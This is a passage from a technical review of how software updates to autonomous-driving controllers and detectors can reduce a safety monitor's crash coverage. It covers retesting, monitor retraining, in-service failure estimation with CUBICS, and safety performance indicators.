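| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 to 0.32 | 73% to 54% | 0.130 to 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 to 0.51 | 75% to 60% | 0.173 to 0.204 |
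| Twice the number of both | 0.74 to 0.55 | 74% to 60% | 0.192 to 0.220 |

The fifth controller was safer without the monitor at every traffic level, yet the monitored car crashed more often with this controller. With twice the vehicles, it crashed 18% more often. The extra training had removed about 41% of the crashes that the monitor could prevent but increased the number it could not prevent by 18%.

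Averaged over the four levels, the monitored car crashed 0.154 times per km with the second controller and 0.174 times with the fifth. A developer who reused the second controller's coverage would have predicted 0.107 for the fifth, which is 39% too low, and would have expected the crash rate to fall when it rose.

Reusing the old coverage figure would have worked earlier in training. Between the first and second controllers, crashes without the monitor fell from 0.95 to 0.50 per km in default traffic, while coverage stayed at 76%. But the developer would have had to test the second controller with the monitor to know that coverage had not changed.

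With twice the vehicles, the false-alarm rate rose from 0.4% under the first controller to 0.8% under the fifth, so a developer can't reuse that figure either.

Terrosi and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Each row of the table comes from 600 runs per controller, so the row for twice the vehicles includes at most 150 unprevented crashes for the second controller and 240 for the fifth. With counts this small, chance could plausibly explain an 18% difference in rates. Chance is less likely to explain the 13% average increase, and the fall in coverage is much too large to be due to chance.

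The car was also far from ready for the road. Even the fifth controller crashed about once every 3.4 km in default traffic, and CARLA 0.8.4 was an early version of the simulator. All five controllers came from one training process, so we can't tell from the study how often better software makes a monitored car less safe. Terrosi and colleagues present their figures only as proof that it can happen, and say that anyone making a safety argument therefore cannot assume it is rare.

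In this set-up, the monitor could prevent crashes but never cause them, which left out another danger. A better controller might learn bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely, but that make the monitor brake hard in front of another car.

### What is known about learned monitors

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with a learned monitor trained on one version's failures and tested on the next. The closest evidence compares different driving systems. *SRP* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested several monitors on three driving models in CARLA, using the same 44 test routes for each. One monitor, Temporal Consistency, checks for abrupt changes in the car's recent plans and controls. With its threshold set for each model to flag at most 5% of safe frames, it warned before 51% of failures by DriveTransformer, 57% by UniAD and 72% by VAD.

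The ranking of monitors also changed between driving models. SRP, the paper's own monitor, warned before more failures than Temporal Consistency for UniAD and VAD when the thresholds were fixed in advance. For DriveTransformer, Temporal Consistency warned before 60% of failures and SRP before 44%. These three models probably differ more from each other than successive versions of one model do, so an ordinary update may have a smaller effect.

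SRP has an additional problem because it reads the driving model's internal values. Retraining the model can change what those values mean, and the monitor would then apply its old rule to them. Liang and colleagues trained a separate version of SRP for each driving model, using that model's own failures. On 220 new routes, these versions warned before 69% to 72% of failures without any change to their thresholds. But the driving models had not changed either, so these results do not cover retraining. The laser monitor in Terrosi and colleagues' study did not have this problem, but its coverage still fell.

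*A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) studies this problem for driving software in which the perception model changes but the parts that use its output do not. One remedy is "stitching", which adds a small transformation to convert the new model's internal values into a form the old parts can use. A developer might do the same for a monitor. This could make the monitor's inputs meaningful again, but the new perception model would still fail in different situations from the old one, so the developer would have to measure coverage again.

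### Retesting and retraining after an update

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must assess the driving software and monitor together every time the learned part changes. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly recommend using experimental data, where possible, to judge how far the failures of two components coincide. Retesting the pair measures the new coverage directly and can reveal lost coverage and new false alarms under the tested conditions. Retesting takes longer as the detector improves. If the town car's detector failed half as often, observing the same number of failures in ordinary driving would take twice as long. A simulator can shorten this, but testers have to let the new detector make its own mistakes, because replaying the old detector's mistakes would measure the old coverage again.

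A less demanding check is to keep a fixed set of scenarios in which the vehicle would have crashed without the monitor but stopped safely with it, and test every new version on them. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, recommends such tests along with gradual release and a way to return to the previous version. It also warns that successful adaptation "is not evidence that safety survived the update".

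The fixed set of scenarios shows whether the pair still handles known dangers, but it is unlikely to reveal a rare new failure. Suppose the new detector fails at one in every 10,000 crossings that the old one handled. Even if the developer added 500 randomly chosen crossings of that kind, the chance of seeing at least one new failure would be only about 5%. A pass also becomes less informative when developers repeatedly adjust the software until it passes the same scenarios.

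Retraining the monitor can restore some of the lost coverage. Cheng and colleagues retrained EvoEye's monitor offline on its own errors, for one fixed driving system, Apollo, and the monitor would not learn further while in use. They say a developer could adapt it to another system by replacing the parts that read the software's messages, but they have not tested this. After an update to Apollo, the developer would need to collect the new version's failures before retraining the monitor on them. The monitor and the driving software would then both be new, so the old coverage figure would no longer apply.

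Some changes are easier to trace. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, study a rule that overrides a learned controller whenever a simulated vehicle would come closer to an obstacle than its braking distance,

m × v² / (2F)

where m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed towards the obstacle and F its maximum braking force. If worn brakes halve F, the real braking distance doubles. A rule that still contains the old value allows collisions, and updating the value prevents them at some cost to performance. Stolz and colleagues make this correction automatically from a description of the vehicle. There is no comparable formula for a retrained detector, because nobody can calculate from its new internal settings which pedestrians it will miss. For learned controllers, they instead check measured behaviour,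 including how often the rule has to intervene.

### Updating failure estimates in service

Developers can also treat the test result as a first estimate and correct it with data from cars in use. CUBICS, which Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, present, does this separately for each driving situation, such as fog at dawn or rain at night. If a component has succeeded r times and failed s times in a situation, its estimated success rate is

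(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

in the version with no prior preference between success and failure. CUBICS also calculates an uncertainty of 2 / (r + s + 2), which shrinks as data accumulate. If the car is 80% sure that it is in one situation and 20% sure that it is in another, a failure adds 0.8 to the first count and 0.2 to the second.

Herd and colleagues tried the method on a detector and 10,000 labelled road images. The detector found 65% of the people over all conditions, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. For those foggy conditions, the method gives an estimated detection rate of 25% with an uncertainty of 0.083, compared with an uncertainty of 0.0005 on clear days. An engineer can see from these separate results, but not from the overall figure, that the detector may be weak in fog and that more data are needed to be sure.

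The method is less suited to detecting the effects of an update, because it gives old evidence as much weight as new evidence. On clear days, the detector found 2,758 of 4,242 people, or 65%. If a new version found only half of the next 4,242 people, the estimate would still be 57.5%. A developer could start new counts for each software version, but would have almost no evidence just after an update. Herd and colleagues plan to make the method give old data less weight.

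CUBICS also assumes a constant failure rate within each situation. If the detector fails mainly on people in dark clothes at night, a category for night will average those failures with easier cases. Misidentifying the situation makes this worse, since a few clear-day successes recorded as fog can make the detector look noticeably more reliable in fog. CUBICS leaves out situations that nobody has defined.

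Herd and colleagues have so far tested CUBICS only on single components. To track coverage, a developer would have to count outcomes for the detector, monitor and brakes together, and know whether each outcome was a success. People had labelled the test images, but a car on the road has no such labels. If both the detector and the monitor miss a pedestrian, there is usually no record of the miss unless the car hits her.

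### Checking the safety case's assumptions

A safety case for the town car might assume that the detector fails at no more than one hazardous crossing in 1,000 and that the monitor and brakes prevent 99% of the crashes those failures would otherwise cause. For each assumption, engineers can define a safety performance indicator, a quantity they measure during operation to check whether the assumption still holds. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) describes how the teams that build a vehicle can agree on these indicators and on where in the software to measure them.

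Schubert and colleagues suggest substitutes for quantities that safety engineers want to know but the car cannot measure directly, such as the probability that the detector misses a pedestrian on a crossing. The substitutes include how much several networks disagree about the same image, together with the weather, the time of day and the car's speed. A sudden rise in disagreement after an update would be a good reason to investigate, but the level of disagreement looks normal if all the networks miss the same pedestrian.

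Counting the monitor's interventions has a similar weakness. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day in town, receives the update described at the start of this section, which halves the detector's failures but raises the number of unprevented crashes from 10 to 15 per 100 million hours. The monitor then prevents about 18 crashes a year instead of 36, which looks like the expected result of a better detector. But unprevented crashes increase from one every 2.7 years to one every 1.8 years, and confirming that change from crash records alone would take decades.
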